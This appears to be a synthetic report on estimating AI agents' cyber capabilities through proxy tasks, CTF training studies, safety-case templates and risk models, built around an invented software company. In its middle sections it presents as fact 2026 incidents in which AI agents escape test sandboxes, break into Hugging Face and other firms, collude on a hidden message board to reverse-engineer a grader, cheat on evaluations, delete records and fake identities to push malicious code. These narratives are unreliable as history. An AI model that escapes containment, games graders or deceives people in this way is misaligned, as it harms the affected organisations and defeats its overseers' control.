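In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a way to judge which harmless tasks are similar enough to a real task to help predict performance on it. They focus mainly on people who use AI to cause harm, but the idea also applies to agents. In their example, each task has ratings for 18 features, including its complexity, the knowledge and tools it needs, and how easily others could detect it. Evaluators would measure performance on many pairs of harmless (proxy) and real (target) tasks, then check whether the more similar pairs gave better predictions.

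The proposal still needs data. In an invented biology example, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88 per cent chance of being valid. With the same invented parameters, a proxy with zero similarity would have a 68 per cent chance, so these numbers can't guide a real decision. The standard for validity in the appendix is also low. It is a correlation of 0.25, at which the proxy explains only about 6 per cent of the variation in the target, compared with the 25 per cent suggested in the main text. Even a proxy that met the higher standard would not justify a precise correction for one agent.

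### Training on hacking exercises

The closest evidence comes from models trained on some hacking exercises and tested on others. These exercises are safe to run in isolation, but they are full of security content. The results therefore show how far skill carries over within security, but not whether a task without security content, such as one set in a museum archive, would work as well.

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) used a program to generate 5,000 puzzles of 50 types about weak encryption. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on easy puzzles only, because on harder ones it had learned only to earn the small rewards for correct formatting. Training ran for about 250 steps with four puzzles each, so the model trained on at most about 1,000 of the 5,000.

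Afterwards, it solved 88 to 90 per cent of the easy test puzzles at least once in eight attempts. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper's introduction gives a starting score of 35 per cent and its tables imply 10 per cent. The lower figure appears to cover puzzles of all difficulties, in which case comparing it with the later score on easy puzzles exaggerates the gain. The model was also unreliable, as even the most consistent version solved only 24 per cent of the puzzles in at least five of eight attempts.

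Much less of the gain carried over to other tests. On picoCTF, a set of 120 mixed hacking challenges, the best versions solved 18 per cent within eight attempts, up from 7 or 10 per cent (the paper gives both figures). The version trained without hints improved by only one percentage point. Lack of skill doesn't fully explain the low scores, since 95 of the 120 challenges included files the agent couldn't handle efficiently.

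On 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography, one version improved from 4 to 19 per cent and the other two did not improve. Even 19 per cent is strangely low. If each question has eight options and one correct answer, eight random guesses would include the correct answer about 66 per cent of the time, and more often with fewer options. The model was probably failing to answer in a usable form, so better formatting could account for the improvement. Muzsai and colleagues found that most of the improvement in formatting and error-free code came in the first 30 to 50 training steps, while the share of puzzles solved rose gradually from 10 to 30 per cent.

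Two further experiments used much more varied exercises. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, built 658 working challenges from a public archive. They had two models attempt them and kept 486 successful records, covering 274 challenges. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, simulated challenges instead of building working ones. One language model played the contestant and another played the computer, inventing each command's output with the help of a published solution. This produced 9,464 training records.

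Both teams trained Qwen3 models to imitate their records and removed material that overlapped with their tests. The table shows the percentage of challenges the 32-billion-parameter model solved.

| Training | InterCode-CTF (91 tasks) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| CTF-Dojo | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
| Cyber-Zero | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |

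After training, the CTF-Dojo model solved 103 challenges, up from 71. Half of the 32 extra successes were on InterCode-CTF, the high school exercises. The model also solved more of the university and professional challenges, but it still failed more than four-fifths of them.

Cyber-Zero provides some evidence that skill on harmless analogues carries over, because its models learned from invented computer output and then did better on real computers. But the invented material still contained real hacking methods. CTF-Dojo's records came from working systems, but Milner and colleagues object that CTF-Dojo checked only whether each attempt produced the right flag. Some of the records may therefore have taught the model shortcuts.

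### Training without security content

*Cyber-Zero* also includes a more direct test of whether harmless training carries over. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM, a set of models trained to fix software bugs, on the same hacking challenges. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7 per cent of them, compared with 23.2 per cent for a general model of the same size and family. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none, while its counterpart solved 10.8 per cent. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that skill at debugging doesn't transfer to security.

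Other results suggest a narrower conclusion. The smaller bug-fixing model often failed to follow basic instructions, so its score of zero is weak evidence about its hacking skill. After Cyber-Zero training, the two bug-fixing models scored 16.7 and 26.3 per cent, close to the 16.8 and 27.9 per cent that the general models scored after the same training. The bug-fixing practice had apparently limited them to one way of working without greatly reducing what they could learn. Training on museum archives could have the same effect, so an evaluator who tested only the trained copy on the mock release might wrongly conclude that the original model couldn't do the task.

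Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which sells training data, got much better results. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a far larger model, on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks. The model's scores rose on all six outside benchmarks they tried. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers system administration, science and security as well as programming, its score rose from 67.4 to 82.0 per cent. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects take many hours, it completed 5 of 20 tasks instead of 1, although none of its training tasks were that long.

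Mehta and colleagues then compared the two models' attempts at tasks that only the trained model had solved. The original model tended to drop a requirement, test too narrowly or break something that had worked before. They conclude that the trained model had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge of the subject. Because they chose tasks where training had helped, the comparison can't show how often this habit fails to help. An earlier experiment by the same group also found transfer between kinds of work. Training on long office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent.

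Planning, checking and persistence therefore seem to carry over between quite different tasks, at least in some models. The coding agent would rely heavily on these skills to make an unapproved release and would need almost no specialised hacking knowledge, so analogues may work better for this case than for an attack on a browser. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of these experiments used harmless tasks designed to match the structure of an attack.

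### The same problem in biology

Biological risk is harder to test, because evaluators can't responsibly ask a model to design a dangerous pathogen and then make the pathogen to test the design. The forum post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* criticised OpenAI for relying on three multiple-choice tests as proxies for laboratory help when it released o1-preview. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* later described plans to observe novices doing harmless laboratory tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added three tests based on unpublished experiments. One uses a human protein, another uses pseudoviruses that cannot produce infectious offspring, and the third uses viruses that infect bacteria.

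| What the model predicts | Pass mark | GPT-6 Astra | Version trained not to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on the protein SHP2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| How well pseudoviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Mutations in evolving bacterial viruses and plasmids (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

Astra missed all three pass marks, which OpenAI set after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI calls the marks preliminary and difficult to set. It also acknowledges that the pseudovirus test is less relevant to a threat than the design problem it stands for, and that predicting changes in SHP2 is more constrained than open-ended design. These failures support an upper bound on Astra's ability only if designing a dangerous pathogen requires such predictions, and someone might instead succeed by trial and error in a laboratory. Evaluators of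 hacking ability can compare their puzzles with a sealed copy of the target, but biologists have no equally direct check.

### Failing the puzzle but managing the real task

A model can fail an analogue but succeed at the real task because it can use information specific to the real system. The coding agent has worked in the company's build system for six months, and its training data probably included many similar systems. It may immediately identify what a deployment credential does but fail to work out the unfamiliar permissions in a museum archive. An estimate based on the archive task would then be too low.

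The opposite error, an estimate that is too high, occurs when a model masters the archive but doesn't know how the company's release process works. The company might then impose restrictions it doesn't need, but an upper bound based on that estimate would still hold. An estimate that is too low is worse for an upper bound, because the company would rely on a limit the agent can exceed. Any safety case that substitutes the analogue for the real task has to rule out underestimates.

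Missing knowledge is also a poor reason to lower a high estimate, because an agent may be able to look it up. In the CTF-Dojo experiments, Zhuo and colleagues gave six models published solutions as hints, with the flags removed. The average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217 out of 658. Only 150 challenges had a matching solution, so if the hints caused the whole increase, they enabled a solution on about a third of those. But missing knowledge isn't always the obstacle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not clearly benefit from extra guidance in the study of 180 hacking runs described earlier. Milner and colleagues also cite CAIBench, a large collection of security tests, whose designers found that a model's security knowledge did not translate into ability to attack or defend.

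Evaluators can reduce the risk of an underestimate by making the analogue more like the real system. The company could replace the museum archive with a copy of its own build tools, so the agent can use what it knows about them, and explicitly allow the agent to use any credential it finds to publish a harmless text file. If the agent fails in the archive but succeeds with the copy, the archive was too unfamiliar to support an upper bound on its ability.

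Evaluators should also count how often a model fails an analogue but succeeds at the matching realistic task. Even if models fail 30 analogues and then fail all 30 matching tasks, the true rate of success after a failed analogue could be as high as about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This bound assumes that the 30 cases are independent and that the next model resembles the ones already tested.

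## How have past estimates compared with what models later did?

An estimate can be wrong about the model that evaluators tested, or it can be accurate but go out of date when a better model appears. Only the first is a reason to distrust the method, since an outdated estimate just needs a new test. The two can be hard to tell apart because the model, the scaffold and the token budget often change together.

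### Ceilings that newer models passed

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reported no successes on the hardest tasks in its benchmark of escapes from software containers. Within about two months of publication, a newer model with a larger token budget had saturated the benchmark.

Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial network, also seemed to mark a limit on what models could do. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had completed it. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts by mid-May 2026, about a month after the model's launch.

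The published ceiling stood for about a month, but it was already too low for the version in use. Epoch AI explains that the stronger checkpoint, which passed the ceiling, was the one Anthropic had given its partners on 7 April. The earlier checkpoint may not have been much worse. It failed all ten of its attempts, but if the two checkpoints were equally able, there would still be about a one in ten chance that all three successes came from the newer one.

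The same confusion affected a public argument about whether Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found the April version about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, so some of the sceptics were right about that checkpoint, but Anthropic's partners were not using it.

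### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym, the benchmark on turning known flaws into exploits, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrative control in several parts of the company's systems in less than 13 hours.

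The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The internal model did most of the work. OpenAI first described it as "even more capable" than Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI later described it as comparable to Sol in scale and trained for persistence and for work with other agents.

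OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, two days before the agents first ran code at Hugging Face. The card rated Sol "High" for cyber capability, one level below "Critical". It reported that Sol could find flaws and build parts of exploits, but had not been able to complete an attack on a hardened target by itself. In AISI's tests for the card, Sol solved 95 per cent of the expert tasks and completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, but never finished Doing Life, a 23-step range with somewhat better defences. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if someone gave it access and told it to attack.

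Irregular had also tested Sol on real products, and Sol found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and several current phone models. So the earlier tests had shown that it could exploit real systems. This is consistent with a "High" rating, which OpenAI defines to cover models that automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

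Sol's part in the break-in does not clearly exceed this estimate. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server by reproducing a method other agents had already worked out, and the system blocked its attempts to get further. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private data. After the incident, OpenAI also rated the August release of Sol "High".

OpenAI has published no earlier score or risk rating for the internal model, so evaluators cannot count its break-in as the failure of a published estimate. The test it broke out of was partly meant to measure its ability. Evaluators can therefore treat the break-in as a reason to contain a model before its first test as if it were already dangerous.

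METR (2026) had also tested Sol before release, on software and research tasks rather than hacking. Sol cheated so often that discarding those attempts left no data for several long tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval is so wide that almost nothing Sol did later could have contradicted it, and METR did not regard the estimate as robust. METR instead concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far beyond existing models.

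#### Twelve hundred agents instead of one

Most of Sol's published scores come from agents working separately, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack worked as a group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. About 700 of them joined the attack. They reached milestones that METR thinks none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments.

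The board also saved progress, so a new agent could start from what hundreds of others had found. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that pooling work took the agents well beyond what one could do alone. In June OpenAI had warned that benchmark thresholds cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, but it had not quantified the effect. If the software company runs many copies of its coding agent that can all write to the same build system, a test of a single copy could be just as misleading.

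METR's account has gaps. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, used often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, and did not see every message. The counts of participating agents are approximate, but an error of a few dozen would not change the conclusion.

#### What the benchmark would have recorded

Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. During the break-in, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. The agents were looking for a way to pass tasks they could not solve. Most already had the flag but believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

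OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so its scores could have misrepresented an agent's ability. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag without exploiting its target, or failed by withholding the flag even after helping to break into a real company.

Incidents in earlier runs gave better warning than the scores did. Agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and a month later others gained administrator rights over an internal software store. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the evaluation, but they decided they did not need to stop it. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

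### Break-ins that needed little skill

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had searched its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure and found four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during capture-the-flag exercises.

| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four runs, downloaded user data and deleted records |
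| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covers all but the Opus 4.6 case, says that the models used basic techniques and exploited no complex flaws. Their scores had already implied at least this much ability. Opus 4.7 had passed 48.6 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks, and Mythos 5 had completed 36.7 per cent of its runs on Irregular's long attack scenarios. The Decoder reports that in April AISI had concluded from its ranges that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. The Claude models attacked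 real organisations in much the same way, but they also gained the initial access themselves.

Opus 4.7 scored very low on ExploitGym but still broke into a company, because the break-in did not require an advanced exploit. Treating its score on such a hard test as an upper bound would have wrongly suggested that the model was nearly harmless.

Anthropic's larger error was in judging what its models were inclined to do. It says its testing before release did not predict the incidents because it had never set an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but by September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the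 risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

The incident in AISI's exercise, described earlier, is harder to use as a test of ability. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. These were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent) and one of the 35 with Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

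AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe, though it had chosen to allow internet access. The failed attempts do not show the limit of the agents' ability to deceive people. AISI says that several nearly succeeded and that the outcome depended on human vigilance. A different maintainer might have accepted the code, and a test of technical skill would not have measured how likely that was.

### A warning before Astra's release

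With Astra, testing gave OpenAI a warning before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that results from the past few days, together with expert assessments, meant it could not rule out "Critical" capability. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things without human guidance:

- develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems
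- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal

OpenAI gathered more evidence and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the threshold. Its evidence included the expert tests on a browser and an operating system and the new benchmark of recent V8 flaws, described earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release with stronger safeguards on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

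Later tests support ranking Astra above Sol, since Astra broke through Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, and Sol never did. OpenAI's July finding that Sol could not complete attacks on hardened targets still looked right months later, at least in simulation. The evidence for "many" hardened systems is weaker, because OpenAI has described complete exploits against only two targets.

The warning came before customers could use Astra, but after OpenAI had started using it internally. The Hugging Face break-in happened when another model was at the same stage. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the incident, but on 19 July agents running a different model in Astra's family gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems. An estimate that comes just before release is too late to protect the developer's own network or anyone the model can reach from it.

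### Scores that promised too much

Sol is also the clearest case of a score that would have led to an overestimate. It had solved nearly all of OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges and all of Irregular's separate tasks, but on real products with their normal defences it solved only 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10 per cent. It solved 4 of the 67 that Irregular rated Hard and none of the 9 rated Elite. Irregular found that it still struggled to attack hardened targets, stay hidden and reason consistently through long tasks.

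The scores could have misled readers into expecting Sol to break into nearly every real product, but nobody had published such a forecast. In Irregular's later comparison with Astra, Sol's success rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent overall and from 6 to 17 per cent on Hard challenges. The set of challenges had changed, and chance may explain part of the rise, but an evaluator who treated the July result as Sol's limit would have set that limit too low.

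Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI's index supports the claim about exploiting flaws, but Epoch AI judged the size of the advance in finding them unclear, partly because of the extra spending described earlier.

### The direction of the errors

In these cases, whether an estimate was too high or too low depended as much on the target as on the method. Sol was less capable against well-defended products than its high scores on separate tasks and capture-the-flag challenges suggested. Opus 4.7 scored low on difficult exploits but could do more to a company with weak defences than those scores implied. Simulated networks gave the most accurate estimates for weakly defended targets, but the Cooling Tower result underestimated the version of Mythos Preview already in use. Tests of isolated agents also underestimated agents that could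 share their work. None of the cases tested an estimate from harmless analogues, so we can't tell from them whether that method is more or less accurate than the others.

The cases are few and are not a random sample. A benchmark that remains unsolved attracts less attention than one that a new model suddenly solves, so estimates seem to go out of date faster than they do. Break-ins become known only if someone notices them, and the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity. Anthropic found its first three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, but that fraction is not a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents in the other runs tried to attack a real system and failed.

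Most of the evidence also comes from the companies whose models were involved, and the incidents are not independent. Nearly all happened between April and July 2026, and Mythos 5 and Sol each appear in two of the three organisations' reports. In every incident, evaluators had switched off the usual safeguards and told the agents to hack something. The software company's agent has instructions to fix bugs, so the incidents are better evidence of what it might be able to do than of how often it would try to hack something.

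## How can the evidence be combined for one deployed agent?

The software company may have several kinds of test result, but none directly shows whether this coding agent, in this build system, could get unapproved code onto customers' machines. To reach an answer from these results, the company needs an argument whose steps other people can check.

### The inability argument

Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. A developer works through four stages:

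1. Choose the risk models. Each names an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model enables a technical non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
2. Choose proxy tasks for each risk model. The example uses one set of capture-the-flag challenges on finding flaws and another on exploiting them. The pass mark depends on how well apprentices would do with only an internet search to help them.
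3. Choose the evaluation settings. The model might work alone, work with hints from an evaluator, or assist human volunteers. Testing only volunteers could miss an attacker who builds the model into a more capable agent.
4. Run the tests and check the results. If the model stays below the pass mark in every setting, the developer concludes that it does not pose this risk.

Two kinds of inference connect the stages. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones. For instance, a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if it poses none under any of the listed risk models, provided a side-claim holds that the list is complete. Substitution replaces a claim that is hard to test with a similar one that is easier to test, such as "fails these challenges" for "cannot find flaws in real infrastructure". This requires a side-claim that the challenges and test conditions represent the real task.

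For the coding agent, decomposition would split the harm into the three routes to an unapproved release: using the credential, persuading an engineer to approve the release carelessly, and exploiting a flaw in the build system. Substitution would replace a real release with one in a mock build system.

Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. Several apply to the coding agent with little change.

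| Defeater in the template | Equivalent for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Governments may keep some attack methods secret | The build system may have flaws nobody has found |
| Evaluators may prefer tasks the model fails | Engineers who rely on the agent may choose tests that clear it |
| Separate scores may miss how skills interact | The agent may combine a harmless permission with a forgotten token |
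| Others may know better elicitation techniques | A new scaffold may improve the agent |
| Training demonstrations may be poor | The engineers' example may not suit the model |

A list of known risks can't include attacks nobody has thought of. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release and an emergency plan for withdrawing the model. These safeguards could fail because the harm might happen too fast and the developer would have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw the product.

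The template treats every claim as either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that assigning probabilities might be more accurate. Small doubts compound, so a developer who is 95 per cent sure of each of ten independent claims can be only about 60 per cent sure that all ten are true.

AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* adds that confidence in a model's inability should fall as its scores approach the pass mark. The strongest models now exceed any plausible pass mark for general hacking ability, so their developers can't use an inability argument. A company might still be able to use one for a single agent with restricted access.

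### Does failing an easy task rule out harder ones?

Goemans and colleagues' template doesn't require developers to test every risk model. They argue that if an AI model cannot carry out the least sophisticated harmful tasks, it is unlikely to be dangerous under the other risk models. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that tasks are difficult for AI models in roughly the order evaluators expect.

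Some evidence supports this. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that models rarely solve a Cybench task that took people a long time without also solving quicker ones. It cites a 2024 British and American test of five models, all of which reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks that the fastest human team had finished within 32 minutes, but few of the longer ones.

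The order is much less clear on real products, where GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the challenges that Irregular rated Easy than on those rated Hard. A model can also fail an easy task for a trivial reason, such as a badly formatted command. The premise is therefore safer for an average over many varied tasks than for a single task, so a developer who relies on it should test several easy tasks of different kinds.

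The easiest harmful task also depends on the agent's access. For the coding agent, it is probably publishing an unapproved release with a credential it already uses for approved ones. If the agent can do that, the inability argument fails, however badly the agent performs on other tasks.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

Quantitative risk models give a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. The research organisation SaferAI builds them by asking experts what a benchmark score implies about each step of an attack.

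The pilot study by Murray and colleagues considers a cybercrime group attacking a large American company. Experts assessed only one step, developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had given the group a 25 per cent chance of succeeding at this step without AI. For each of five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty, the experts estimated the group's chance if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve. Their estimates implied a 30 to 35 per cent chance with the models of the time, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve all of Cybench. The best models have since come close to solving all of it.

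Much of that uncertainty came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. For a task that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55 to 60 per cent, and two in the other each gave 33 per cent. The first group thought a model able to solve such hard tasks would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought real malware development involves many connected problems that a self-contained exercise leaves out. Testing the model on more such exercises would not settle this, because the experts disagreed about what a given score means. Five experts are also too few to show which view is more common.

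Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine complete attack scenarios, using the method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. The chance that an attempt succeeds is calculated by multiplying the chances of success at each step, which experts estimate assuming the previous step succeeded.

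One scenario is a ransomware attack on a small company. With the best AI of late 2025, the most likely chance of success was 1.6 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.4 to 15 per cent. With AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks used, it was 4.4 per cent, with a range from 1.3 to 18 per cent. The ranges overlap so much that even a large improvement in benchmark scores is a poor guide to how many more attacks would succeed.

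These figures came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers prompted to play five cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts estimated the same scenario, and the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of theirs on average. However, the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. In two other scenarios, the simulated estimates implied that current AI would reduce the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts giving ranges that were too narrow, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

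A commenter on the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubts that multiplying so many estimates is worthwhile and would rather ask experts directly about the damage, partly because the number of attacks could rise sharply if a method became very profitable. That uncertainty matters less for a single company, which knows how many copies of its agent it runs.

### Ability is only part of risk

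Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object to treating capability scores as measures of risk. They say that assessing a risk requires identifying the hazard and estimating how often it will occur and how much harm it will do. A benchmark identifies a hazard and provides part of the information needed to estimate how often it will occur. It doesn't show whether attackers would adopt an AI tool, which depends on whether the tool saves them money, lets them reach more victims, is easy to use and gets past defences.

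Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Experiments had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Another group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop that year and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the attackers. Researchers may also have measured the wrong skill, since some scammers reportedly write implausible messages on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply.

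The phishing figures are weaker evidence than they look. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* argues that data on cybercrime damage are too incomplete to reveal gradual increases caused by AI, partly because victims report so little. Reported phishing figures may miss such increases too. Researchers can also keep capability scores and add the missing factors to a risk model. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combines attackers' capability with their willingness and the resulting damage, and Swanda himself co-authored SaferAI's nine cyber models.

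Most of the missing factors concern whether human attackers would use a tool, so they don't affect whether the coding agent could make an unapproved release. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda are right that the company also needs to estimate how likely the agent is to try and how much harm the released code would do.

### Testing the system at risk

According to the Frontier Model Forum, how test performance translates into risk is an open question. A company can avoid part of that question by testing its agent on systems like the company's own, with the same access the agent has in deployment.

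In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, an insider's access raises the chance of success more than a large gain in skill does. Without AI, the most likely estimates of success are 60 per cent for getting in, 50 per cent for running code, 70 per cent for gaining higher privileges and 65 per cent for moving between machines. An agent that already has all the access it needs skips these steps, which multiplies its chance of success by roughly seven. If AI could solve every task in both benchmarks, the product of the most likely estimates for the four steps would only about double.

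Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges, on which Sol succeeded once and GPT-6 Astra ten times. OpenAI built it around software like that in its own internal systems. The targets were runtimes (which run programs), parsers (which read files) and egress proxies (which control what traffic may leave a network).

| Target | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runtimes | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| File parsers | 0 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
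| Egress proxies | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The breakdown by software type is more useful than the total, because a company can look up the type it depends on. If Astra's only obstacle were a runtime, the relevant figure would be 4 of 5 rather than 10 of 22. With only five challenges, though, its true success rate on such targets could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. Neither figure is Astra's chance of escaping from OpenAI's systems, which OpenAI says are also protected by containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines.

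In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI tested models on a copy of its own cloud platform that had the same defences as the live platform but contained no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data or credentials. The coding agent is in a similar position, because it also starts inside the system with legitimate access.

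One model, working as an autonomous agent, used less than £150 in tokens to find a way to reach other users' work and data. It had to link five independent steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event, but a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use credentials.

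Asking a model to review the source code was much less reliable. This method produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Engineers spent so much time checking the reports that this became the most labour-intensive method. A company that only asked a model to list the routes through its build system could therefore greatly overestimate what its agent could do. AISI's successful attack is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't give a success rate because AISI doesn't say how many attempts failed.

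### A worked example

All the test results in this example are invented. The software company fixes the model version, scaffold and token budget. It then asks how likely the agent would be to get unapproved code onto a customer's machine in one determined attempt, before anyone stopped it. It decides beforehand to conclude that the agent "could" do this if the whole estimated range is above 10 per cent, "could not" if the whole range is below 1 per cent, and neither otherwise.

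The engineers test the three routes with whichever methods suit them.

| Route | Component skills | Attacks on a sealed copy | Harmless analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the credential | 51% | 12 of 20 runs | 55–60% |
| Persuade an engineer | Not tested | Not tested | 2 of 30 changes approved |
| Exploit a flaw in the build system | 12% | 0 of 10 runs | None close enough |

For the credential route, the agent recognises that the credential would work without approval 60 per cent of the time, plans the release correctly 90 per cent of the time and carries it out 95 per cent of the time. Multiplying these gives 51 per cent. The agent solves 75 per cent of the held-out museum archives, but earlier models did 15 to 20 points worse on a mock release than on the archives. In the copy of the build system, where engineers watch for alerts as usual, it succeeds in 12 of 20 runs (95 per cent confidence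 interval 36 to 81 per cent).

The three estimates agree, but the company shouldn't treat them as independent. They all use the same model and scaffold, so one elicitation failure could lower them all. Averaging them would also give too much weight to the less direct tests. The company therefore takes its range from the copy and uses the other two as checks. If those two had been far lower, the engineers would have looked for a shortcut in the copy or a step missing from their list.

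To test the persuasion route, the company tells the agent to hide a harmless marker in 30 ordinary code changes. The engineers have agreed to take part but don't know which changes contain the marker, and they approve two of the 30. This gives a range of 1 to 22 per cent for the chance that a marked change is approved. In a real attack, the agent would get only one try, because an engineer who noticed the hidden code would cut off its access.

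For the last route, the agent finds 40 per cent of planted flaws and exploits 30 per cent of those it finds, so it exploits 12 per cent of planted flaws overall. It fails in all ten runs on the copy, which has no planted flaws. By the earlier rule for repeated failures, its true success rate there could still be as high as 26 per cent.

The company then adds a margin for weak elicitation. Its last improvement to the scaffold doubled the agent's odds of success on practice tasks, so it assumes it may have missed another of the same size. Doubling the odds changes a probability *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The company applies this only to the upper ends, because weak elicitation can only make the agent look less able than it is.

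| Route | Range from tests | Range with margin |
|---|---|---|
| Use the credential | 36–81% | 36–90% |
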